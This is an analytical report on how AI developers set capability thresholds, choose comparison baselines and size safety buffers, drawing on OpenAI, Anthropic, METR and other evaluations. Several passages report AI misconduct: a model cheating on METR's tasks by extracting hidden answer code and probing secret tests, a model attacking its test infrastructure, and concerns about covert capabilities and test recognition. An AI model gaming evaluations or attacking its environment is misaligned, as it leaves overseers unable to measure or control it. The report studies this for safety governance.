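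On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra had reached the Critical threshold. Astra had scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, which runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws in one of its attacks. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control.

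This evidence is strong but does not quite match the definition. OpenAI described successes against a browser and an operating system, whereas the threshold refers to "many" critical systems and flaws of every severity. OpenAI also paraphrased "without human intervention" as "without a person guiding each step", which is easier to satisfy. If the evidence fell short of the literal threshold, OpenAI was being cautious when it designated the model anyway.

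OpenAI's response is harder to reconcile with its framework. OpenAI had written that if a model reached the Critical threshold, it would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The published framework details such measures only for the High level, and OpenAI had expected to update it before any model became Critical. OpenAI did not mention the halt clause in its announcements of 7 August, 18 August or 1 September. It paused parts of the work and continued smaller experiments under stricter controls. On 28 August, four days before it announced the designation, it restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra.

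OpenAI could reply that the new controls were the missing standard and that it had stopped the work that did not meet them, which would be a defensible reading of the clause. But nobody outside the company could check the controls against a standard written beforehand, because OpenAI developed them while it was deciding whether they were sufficient. OpenAI had a published description of what High required when it treated earlier models as High, but it had no such description when it took the same precaution at Critical, so it improvised its response.

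OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. The model refused 91.5 percent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, including classifiers and restrictions on who could use the most advanced abilities, still had to catch the remaining requests, about one in twelve. In a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56 percent of runs, while Astra never did. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards would also stop some harmless work, and OpenAI expected mistaken interruptions even in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

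OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity about seven months before it first treated one as Critical. High was a capability threshold that also served as an early warning of Critical, but in those seven months OpenAI did not publish the standard it had promised. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large reinforcement learning run, and announced work on a framework for this. A list of posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* page includes no new Preparedness Framework. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for research, internal use and public release.

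### Anthropic's checks by compute and by time

A developer also needs a rule for when to test for dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months to catch gains from later training and better ways of using the model. Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the training methods, so doubling both quadruples it.

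Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, required a full assessment if a model had four times the effective compute of the last one fully assessed, or if six months' worth of additional training and elicitation methods had accumulated. The factor of four was unchanged from the previous version, but the interval was longer, to give evaluators more time to do the work properly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, had a tighter compute rule, calling for tests whenever effective compute more than doubled. The 2025 version instead bases the decision on whether a new or changed model has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold that existing safeguards do not address.

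With fixed triggers, staff can't postpone a test just because they expect it to find nothing interesting. Fixed triggers also make it possible to calculate how often a company must test. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, it would quadruple in about seven months and double in less than four months. But effective compute measures general progress, and a little specialised training could greatly improve one dangerous skill while adding little effective compute. The time limit partly covered this gap, though it could still leave a new skill untested for months.

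After a full assessment under version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic had to show that the model was far enough below each capability threshold. If it could not, it had to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI later described taking the same precaution, which Anthropic had already made an obligation. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer made the decision based on a written capability report. OpenAI acknowledged following that format when it introduced its own reports.

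Anthropic first applied the rule to one of its models in May 2025. It had ruled out that any earlier model had crossed its CBRN threshold for people with basic technical training. It could not rule this out for Claude Opus 4, though it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold, so it released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a package of stricter safeguards. These included classifiers that block dangerous answers in real time and better protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic ruled out the need for the next level up. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day under the older safeguards.

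Eight days earlier, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy had dropped the requirement that Level 3 security protect against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic left the capability threshold unchanged but made the safeguards required after crossing it easier to meet. A rule that fixes only the threshold lets a developer do this.

### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February. It moved the safety levels, which had linked each capability threshold to a package of safeguards, to an appendix. The main text now separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic itself will do, which is mostly to publish a roadmap of safety goals and regular Risk Reports. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant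 lead over a competitor.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* cautiously defends the change, arguing that being honest about a company's constraints is better than making commitments it will not keep. GovAI adds that the result depends on how Anthropic carries out the policy and how other developers react. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic broke promises people had relied on for important decisions, and describes flexibility as the new policy's basic principle. Both can be right, since the old promise may have been unrealistic, but people could tell when Anthropic had broken it, and a flexible policy is much harder to break.

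The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) illustrates the new approach. Its assessment of misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, rests on claims about likelihood. Anthropic argues, for instance, that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm from one hidden form of misalignment. Anthropic also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. This approach is closer to a risk threshold than a capability threshold, because it combines what a model can do, what it is inclined to do and how well the safeguards work. Koessler and colleagues had advised against basing decisions mainly on such estimates until they became more reliable, and outsiders have little way to check a judgement such as "somewhat likely".

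Anthropic still uses capability thresholds for some dangers. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, applies two levels to chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. The threshold for AI research is a sustained twofold speed-up attributable to AI. The August Risk Report has sections on how Anthropic's thresholds for AI research and novel weapons changed since the previous report.

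This threshold is hard to apply because it counts only the speed-up attributable to AI, so the company has to estimate how fast it would have worked without its own product. Suppose a company's research moves three times as fast as before. If extra staff and computers alone would have made it one and a half times as fast, AI accounts for a factor of two and the model is at the threshold. If they would have doubled the pace, AI accounts for a factor of only one and a half and the model is below the threshold.

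In November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), an AI-written Swedish news article, relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy before its stock market listing. The article also covers criticism of Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself, so the activation may have concerned AI research. This second-hand account is too weak to establish which threshold, if any, a model had reached.

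Anthropic has also slowed down without citing an alert. It delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and stated that the decision was unrelated to any safety incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back "when something looks wrong". This trigger is much looser than a capability threshold. It can cover dangers that nobody thought to define, but only if people recognise them.

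### Shanghai AI Laboratory's two lines

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory, sorts models into three zones using the yellow and red lines proposed in *Towards AI-45° Law*. The yellow line serves as an early warning. Developers can release models below it, in the green zone, normally and keep monitoring them. If a model falls between the lines, they should strengthen safeguards and control its deployment. A model beyond the red line poses an intolerable risk, and its developer should suspend deployment, development or both.

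The yellow line has a general response attached to it, whereas Google's alert threshold leads first to a closer assessment. The yellow line resembles OpenAI's High threshold, since both require safeguards before a model reaches the most serious level. But OpenAI also has indicative scores below High, so a model can trigger two successive warnings before it reaches Critical.

The laboratory applied the scheme to recent models from several developers. It found that none had crossed a red line, and none had crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation. The researchers could not rule out that most of the models were also in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks, and called for more detailed threat models and deeper assessment.

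So the same uncertainty arose with the two-line design, but at a lower level. This is an advantage because a developer unsure whether its model has crossed the yellow line can take moderate precautions and keep testing, while one unsure about the red line has to consider stopping. But the laboratory was assessing models built by other organisations, and could not add safeguards to them or restrict their release. Its results show how the lines sort models, but are not evidence that a developer would act if its model crossed one.

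### Four points of comparison

| Developer | Is the line numerical? | Who decides? | What does an alert set off? | Can the line change afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preset test scores give the warning; most capability thresholds are verbal | The chief executive or a designee, advised by an internal group; the board can reverse the decision | Further review, then safeguards before release at High and during development at Critical | Yes, by the normal internal procedure |
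| Anthropic | Mostly verbal, with a twofold speed-up for AI research | Company leadership, with some outside review | Safeguards under a policy that now leaves more to judgement | Yes; it changed two thresholds in 2026 and reported the changes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Test results place models in zones; the red lines describe intolerable risks | The laboratory assigns the zones | Stronger safeguards at yellow, suspension at red | Yes, in new versions of its framework |
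| Google | A mixture of scores and expert judgement | An internal governance body | Closer assessment and a response plan | Yes, even after a model has crossed it |

The clearest numbers concern AI research, but even these differ between developers. One of OpenAI's definitions of Critical self-improvement is moving from one generation of models to the next in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is a fivefold speed-up, whereas Anthropic's threshold is a twofold speed-up caused by AI. OpenAI also has a lower threshold, reached when a model is worth as much as giving every researcher a skilled engineering assistant, but this would be hard to convert into a rate of progress.

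All four developers make the decision themselves, although Anthropic has given outsiders a larger role in reviewing it. According to Anthropic's changelog, version 3.2 of its policy, from April 2026, allows the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of a Risk Report. The trust, which can appoint members of Anthropic's board, must also approve the reviewers. By July, Anthropic had reached version 3.4, the fifth version in less than five months.

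Frequent revision is reasonable while the science is new, and Anthropic lists its revisions, so readers can see which thresholds have changed. But the list doesn't show whether a model would have crossed the old threshold, and Google also left this unclear for its CBRN alert.

Competition gives developers another reason to change their rules. OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a model at High or Critical without comparable protection. It must first confirm the release, judge that reducing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly and keep its own protection stronger than the rival's. These conditions prevent OpenAI from simply matching the least careful developer, but a rival's decision can still weaken OpenAI's safeguards. Under Anthropic's new conditions, whether it pauses also depends on what its rivals do.

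OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed a series of common capability thresholds to reduce this pressure. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. Altman and Brockman suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. For the first threshold, the safeguards would centre on whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. InfoCom reports that the two left open how anyone would enforce the limits.

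Developers could follow perplexity throughout training. Like effective compute, it tracks general progress, so a company could use it to decide when to test for a dangerous skill, but not to determine whether the model has that skill. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has acknowledged that different laboratories' figures are hard to compare and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI published its own figures in support of the proposal, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

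## What should a result be compared with?

Evaluators cannot tell from a raw score alone whether to raise an alert. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the company's Beam model scored 52 percent on a virology test. That looks alarming compared with the 21 percent that expert virologists scored on the same questions, but ordinary compared with the 56 percent scored by another model that anyone can download.

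Evaluators use five main baselines: experts, novices with only the internet, existing non-AI tools, the developer's previous model, and the best publicly available model. Each comparison measures something different, and developers have not agreed on which baseline to use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that this inconsistency can create a false sense of safety. Two companies may both report little added risk after comparing their models with different baselines.

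### Expert virologists

A comparison with experts shows whether a model has knowledge that few people have. The Virology Capabilities Test, on which Beam scored 52 percent, covers laboratory methods and troubleshooting failed experiments. Virologists developed and reviewed the questions, which exclude explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the test-taker gets credit only for selecting every correct statement and no incorrect ones.

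Reflection AI tested 13 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on the July 2026 version. It ran each model three times on the 107 questions that need no images. GLM-5.2 scored highest at 56.4 percent, followed by Inkling 1T at 55.5 percent, and Beam tied for third. The experts scored 21.1 percent.

All-or-nothing scoring magnifies small differences, so these models do not know more than twice as much as the experts even if they score more than twice as high. If every question had seven statements and mistakes were independent, an expert who judged 80 percent of the statements correctly would get 21 percent of the questions right. A model that judged 91 percent correctly would get 52 percent right.

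The comparison can also mislead because answering virology questions is much easier than doing virology. Someone still has to carry out the advice, and a beginner may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. Beating the experts also no longer distinguishes one model from another. On a similar test about pathogens of biosecurity concern, all 13 models scored between 48 and 61 percent, while the expert reference score was 31 percent. A company that raised an alert whenever a model beat the experts would have raised one for all 13.

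Expert scores are more useful for ruling out danger. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers whose models are well behind the leading ones, sets alert thresholds significantly below the scores of both experts and reference models. On BioLP-Bench, a test of biological laboratory protocols, experts averaged 38.4 percent. A developer whose model scores far below that can save its expensive tests for stronger models.

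### Novices with only the internet

Many capability thresholds concern how much a model helps people with little training. The most direct way to measure this uplift is a trial in which researchers randomly assign novices to work with or without a model.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. When Google assessed Gemini 3 Pro, it considered early results from a trial with a matching design. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked through up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, their tasks modelled how to produce a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease.

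The researchers gave 77 participants internet access and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had only the internet, with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. Nobody taught either group the techniques or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

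The main measure was how many people completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the model group did so (5.2 percent), compared with five in the internet group (6.6 percent). This difference could easily be due to chance.

The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days earlier. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Using a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. But the 95 percent interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so access could have reduced the chance of success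 or more than doubled it. They also ran this analysis only after so few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the comparison they had registered in advance.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the model group to complete the core tasks. Far fewer participants succeeded than they or outside forecasters had expected. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

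A ratio such as 1.4 also leaves out the baseline success rate. Koessler and colleagues advise expressing added risk in absolute terms, because a 5 percent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent increase in deaths from shark attacks. The pooled estimate for the three core tasks together was a factor of 1.32, which would mean about two more successes per 100 novices if applied to the internet group's 6.6 percent. The upper end of the interval, 2.35, would mean about nine more. How serious either increase would be depends on how many people would try and what each success could lead to.

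Trial participants also differ from attackers, in some ways that make them more likely to succeed and others that make them less likely. These novices had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which made their work easier than an attacker's. But an attacker might be more persistent or better at getting answers out of a model. Many participants did not make full use of the model. In the model group, 40 percent never uploaded a photograph for it to analyse, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The baseline is also becoming artificial, because ordinary novices now have language models and researchers need firewalls to recreate an internet without them.

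### How the two results can support opposite decisions

Two companies could assess the same model, follow their own rules correctly and still reach different decisions. Suppose the first raises an alert if the model beats experts at virology troubleshooting, and the second does so if significantly more novices complete a laboratory workflow with the model than without it. On this evidence, only the first company would raise an alert.

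The age of the models explains some of the disagreement, because the test scores come from models available in late 2026 and the trial used models from mid-2025. It cannot explain all of it, because high scores already coexisted with a weak laboratory effect in mid-2025. Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, and leading models at the time were already beating experts on biology benchmarks.

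This is partly because models help more with planning than with physical work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a UK AI Security Institute study in which non-experts wrote protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those using a leading model as for those using only the internet. A novice with a feasible protocol still has to keep cells alive and avoid contamination. A trained virologist can already do this, and may gain a good deal from advice that a novice cannot use.

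The weight given to each kind of evidence should therefore depend on the threat model. If the feared attacker is a novice, the laboratory trial resembles the threat much more closely. If the attacker is a trained scientist stuck on a difficult step, the troubleshooting test is more relevant, although neither test measures how much the scientist would gain.

Even when the threat model concerns novices, the trial is inconclusive. It showed no significant uplift in the main outcome, but its pooled estimate does not rule out a doubling of success, so whether there is an alert again depends on the burden of proof. The trial is even weaker evidence for clearing a model released more than a year later. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Reflection AI says its own laboratory trials, intended for more capable models, are at an early stage.

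### Existing tools

A comparison with existing tools shows what a model adds to the resources an attacker already has, such as downloadable software that exploits known weaknesses. How much it adds depends on the attacker. CSIS compares an attacker's resources to a ladder that is already partly built. A state laboratory has staff, money and equipment, whereas a novice may have almost nothing, so the same model can provide everything the laboratory still lacks but leave the novice far short. A list of available tools is a poor guide to what a novice can do with them. If a model's main contribution is to operate difficult software for the user, an evaluator who treats having the software as being able to use it will underestimate the danger.

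Analysts can also estimate this baseline as a level of risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each part of a scenario as it would be without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, and then estimates how much the models add. The baseline is much less certain for biological attacks, which are rare, than for cyberattacks, which have a long record. The method can't provide a baseline for the danger of an AI system acting outside human control, because there is no earlier version of that danger to compare with.

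The phrase "existing tools" can include AI. Microsoft's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compares a model with available tools and information, "including currently available open-weights models". As more capable models appear, this baseline rises even if the wording stays the same.

### The developer's previous model

Comparing a model with the developer's previous one is much cheaper than running a new laboratory trial, and it shows whether anything important has changed since the last assessment. METR used this comparison for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025. It had already found that further incremental development of models like GPT-5 was unlikely to create serious risks from automated AI research or from models copying themselves beyond human control, and it judged the new model to be another low-risk increment.

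*Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report from the Frontier Model Forum, describes two ways to clear a new model by comparing it with one already assessed. The new model can be cleared if it is less capable than a model the developer has judged safe without safeguards. It can also be cleared if it is about as capable as a model that safeguards have made acceptable, provided it will have the same safeguards.

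Small differences between successive models add up, however. If five successive models each score 20 percent higher than the last, the fifth scores about two and a half times as high as the model they started from. Comparing each new model with the last one that had a full assessment, as Anthropic's old compute rule did, solves this problem. But if that assessment was wrong, every later comparison repeats the mistake. Familiar benchmarks can also miss a new kind of ability. The Frontier Model Forum says a model that can assist with laboratory work in a new way could warrant thorough testing even if its general scores are below those of the leading models.

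### The best model already public

A company can also ask whether releasing its model would give attackers anything they could not get elsewhere. This was Reflection AI's main question about Beam. The company rated Beam's risk "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, meaning that it does not materially expand these threats compared with similar open-weight models.

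The company also used this baseline in a small uplift trial. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, another open-weight model. An expert scored the plans and gave zero to nine people in the Beam group and eight in the Kimi group. The average was 0.4 points with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one participant accounted for about 85 percent of the Kimi group's total.

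Nobody in the trial worked without a model, so it cannot establish Reflection AI's conclusion that neither Beam nor Kimi K3 gives novices material uplift. The many zero scores suggest that most novices got little usable help from either model within five hours. The comparison between the two models is weak evidence that Beam helped no more than Kimi K3.

There is a good case for comparing a model with what is already public. If attackers can download an equally capable model, withholding a new one may deprive researchers and businesses of it without making anyone safer. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible. It would reserve the most intensive testing for open releases that surpass the leading closed models. This is a sensible use of scarce evaluators.

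But every release can raise the baseline for the next. Say that five in 100 novices could complete a dangerous task without AI, and that developers accept one additional success per 100. If each new model adds one success and then becomes the public baseline, ten releases will triple the rate to 15 in 100 without triggering an alert. Beam raised the baseline very slightly, since its 61 percent on the test about dangerous pathogens was the highest score of the 13 models, 0.3 points above GLM-5.2.

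*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this drift and finds that developers do not consistently specify whether their baseline includes modern AI. A pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, is fixed and would reveal the tripling. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) says that making open-weight releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones is a "slippery slope".

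European transport regulators use a similar-looking principle, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the state of the art. But a new train often replaces an old one whose level of safety the public already accepts, whereas a new AI model joins those already in circulation, and nobody has established that their combined risk is acceptable. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, add that someone might combine two models with different strengths to do more harm than either allows alone. Some risks also grow with the number of users, even if the new model is no more capable than its rivals.

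Williams and colleagues found that at least six of 13 published safety frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to comparisons with competitors' models. Meta's 2025 framework had the most permissive wording, counting a model as critical only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Taken literally, this rule would leave two equally dangerous models below the threshold because neither would be unique, although Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applied it.

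Companies also know too little about one another to make these comparisons well. A developer may overestimate a rival's model, or overlook safeguards that the rival keeps secret, and weaken its own protection as a result. Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies count the models that competitors are expected to release, each could behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

The public-model baseline is better suited to choosing a response than to deciding whether to raise an alert. A company can use a fixed pre-AI baseline to check whether a danger exists, then compare its model with public ones to judge how much delaying release would help. If equally dangerous models are already available, delay may achieve little, but the danger still exists and people outside the company need to know about it.

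### How the counting rule changes the result

Evaluators who agree on the baseline can still get different results if they count successes differently. A model that solves a task in 1 percent of attempts has about a 10 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts, if the attempts are independent. The chance rises to 53 percent with 75 attempts, the number Google allowed Gemini 3 Pro on each cyber challenge, and to 87 percent with 200.

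In the water-utility example, lowering the alert threshold from five successes in 100 attempts to one would raise the harmless model's false-alarm rate from about 5 percent to 87 percent.

Whether to use the best result or the average depends on how a failed attempt would affect the attacker. A hacker who can test code privately can try 200 times and use the one version that works, so the evaluator should count the best result. If the first failed attempt would alert the defenders, the success rate per attempt matters more. The average is also more informative when the user cannot recognise a good answer, as when a novice has to choose between ten laboratory plans.

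Reflection AI published both average and best-of-three results for a test in which models tried to alter DNA sequences so that screening software would not detect them. Beam averaged 27.9 percent and ranked eleventh of 13 models. When the company counted only the best of three attempts at each sequence, Beam scored 51.6 percent and rose to fifth. On a related DNA design task, Beam succeeded in 23 of 28 attempts, or 82 percent. The company excluded two further attempts that ran out of time, and counting them as failures would have lowered the score to 77 percent.

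Cheating makes the choice harder, as METR (2026) found when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR was measuring the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's current set has 228 tasks, and only 31 take people eight hours or more. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it used its intermediate submissions to learn about secret tests.

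| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

A company with a 40-hour alert threshold would raise no alert under METR's usual rule but would raise one under either of the others. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. The other two figures would put it far ahead of Opus 4.6.

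None of the three rules works well. Counting cheating as failure shows how much legitimate work the model completed, but a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to do it properly. Google's specialists accepted two of Gemini 3 Pro's shortcuts for roughly that reason. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed, which is why the interval became so wide. Counting cheating attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do, although in a cyber evaluation, breaking into the test's hidden files would itself be evidence of a dangerous skill. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a change of wording could move the result across a threshold.

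METR did not regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research tasks, so it did not believe that Sol had reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. This was reasonable given the evidence available, but an assessment that relies on the trend is least reliable when a model departs from it, which is when an alert would be most useful.

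## How far below the danger point should the alert threshold sit?

If a company sets the alert threshold, the score that raises an alert, just under the capability threshold, its next model may pass both at once. Google's framework says only that the alert comes "marginally earlier" than the danger. A company can instead calculate the safety buffer, the gap between the two thresholds, but the result depends on how fast models improve, and estimates of that have changed sharply within months.

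### Calculating the buffer

The buffer has to cover all the progress models make between the last assessment without an alert and the day the safeguards are ready. That period consists of the wait for the next assessment and the time engineers then need to prepare the safeguards. The wait matters because a model can fall just short of the alert threshold, and the company won't learn that a successor has passed it until the next assessment.

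Suppose a company measures its models by time horizon, as METR does, and believes that danger begins at 40-hour tasks. It tests every two months and needs four months to build safeguards, so the buffer has to cover six months. If time horizons double every four months, they go through one and a half doublings in that period and grow by a factor of about 2.8. Dividing 40 hours by 2.8 puts the alert threshold near 14 hours. In general:

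alert threshold = danger point ÷ 2^(time needed ÷ doubling time)

A model just under 14 hours raises no alert. Two months later, its successor reaches 20 hours and triggers one. Four months after that, models reach 40 hours, just as the engineers finish the safeguards. If the company had counted only the four months of engineering, it would have set the threshold at 20 hours. A model just under 20 hours would then have raised no alert, its successor could have reached 28 hours, and models would have reached 40 hours two months before the safeguards were ready.

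The answer depends heavily on the doubling time. In January 2026, METR calculated three doubling times for its own measure: 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The 89-day figure is based on the fewest models, and METR gave no confidence interval for it. The table applies several doubling times to the invented company, which needs six months in every case.

| Doubling time | Alert threshold | With a twofold allowance for weak elicitation |
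|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 24 hours | 12 hours |
| 196 days | 21 hours | 10 hours |
| 4.7 months | 17 hours | 8 hours |
| 4 months | 14 hours | 7 hours |
| 89 days | 10 hours | 5 hours |

If the company assumes a doubling time of four months but the true figure is 89 days, models go from the 14-hour alert threshold to the 40-hour danger point in about four and a half months. The next test may use up two of those months, which leaves about two and a half months for work that takes four.

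A company can't do much about the rate of progress, but it can change the other quantities. With a four-month doubling time, it could raise the alert threshold to 17 hours if it tested monthly, but would have to lower it to 7 hours if it tested every six months. Annual tests would require a threshold of 2.5 hours, which GPT-5 had already passed in 2025 on METR's measure. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, that annual assessments will be too slow if AI systems with transformative abilities appear in the late 2020s.

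Developers can test often without running a full assessment each time. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, suggests lighter tests at each doubling of effective compute, after each round of post-training and before a model gets new tools.

Preparing safeguards early has an even larger effect. If they are ready before the alert, the buffer only has to cover the two months between tests, and the threshold can rise to 28 hours. A small buffer may then be enough, as it was for Google with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

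The formula assumes smooth growth, but models arrive one at a time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was twice its estimate for the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. A four-month doubling time would have predicted about a 40 percent increase over that period. The buffer should therefore be at least as wide as the largest plausible jump between two releases, even if the average trend suggests a smaller one.

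### Weak elicitation and noisy measurements

If better elicitation could double the measured time horizon, a model that scores 7 hours may really have a 14-hour horizon, so the company has to halve its alert threshold. If time horizons double every four months, halving the threshold has the same effect as adding four months to the time the company needs.

METR's template suggests that developers might base this allowance on precedent. A company could compare each older model's score at release with the best score anyone later got from it, and use the ratio. The allowance should also cover improvements made after the test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview never completed a simulated attack called Cooling Tower, but a newer version of the same model completed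 it in 3 of 10 attempts.

AISI also accepts weak elicitation in one set of tests, limiting models to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) per task to keep results comparable over time. Without the limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. In its larger simulated attacks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens and found that performance would probably improve further with more. A company could likewise use a restricted test to estimate the doubling time and the strongest available setup to decide whether to raise an alert.

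Measurement error can make a result too high or too low. When METR changed its tasks and testing software in January, its estimate for the same GPT-5 model rose from 138 minutes to 214. At a four-month doubling time, that increase equals two and a half months of progress. The same changes lowered its estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent. METR had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks; the other times were estimates. In a separate note on the method's limits, METR (2026) calculates that a different kind of average would lengthen the human times by about 25 percent.

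METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The estimate is below a 14-hour alert threshold, but the interval includes the 40-hour danger point. Lee reports that METR's David Rein has stressed how noisy the measurement is. A company could base its alerts on the top of the interval instead of the central estimate. It would then have a reason to make its tests more precise, since that would reduce false alarms. But the top of the interval for Opus 4.6 was more than five times the central estimate, so a company that always used the top would raise many alerts about harmless models. Whether this approach is worthwhile depends on how burdensome the alerts are.

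### The cost of being wrong

Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, C_miss the cost of failing to raise an alert when it is, and C_false the cost of raising one when it isn't. Staying silent has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Raising an alert has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false. The alert is the cheaper choice when

*p* > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss)

If a false alarm costs $50 million in delay and extra testing and a miss costs $950 million, the company should raise an alert whenever the probability of danger exceeds 5 percent.

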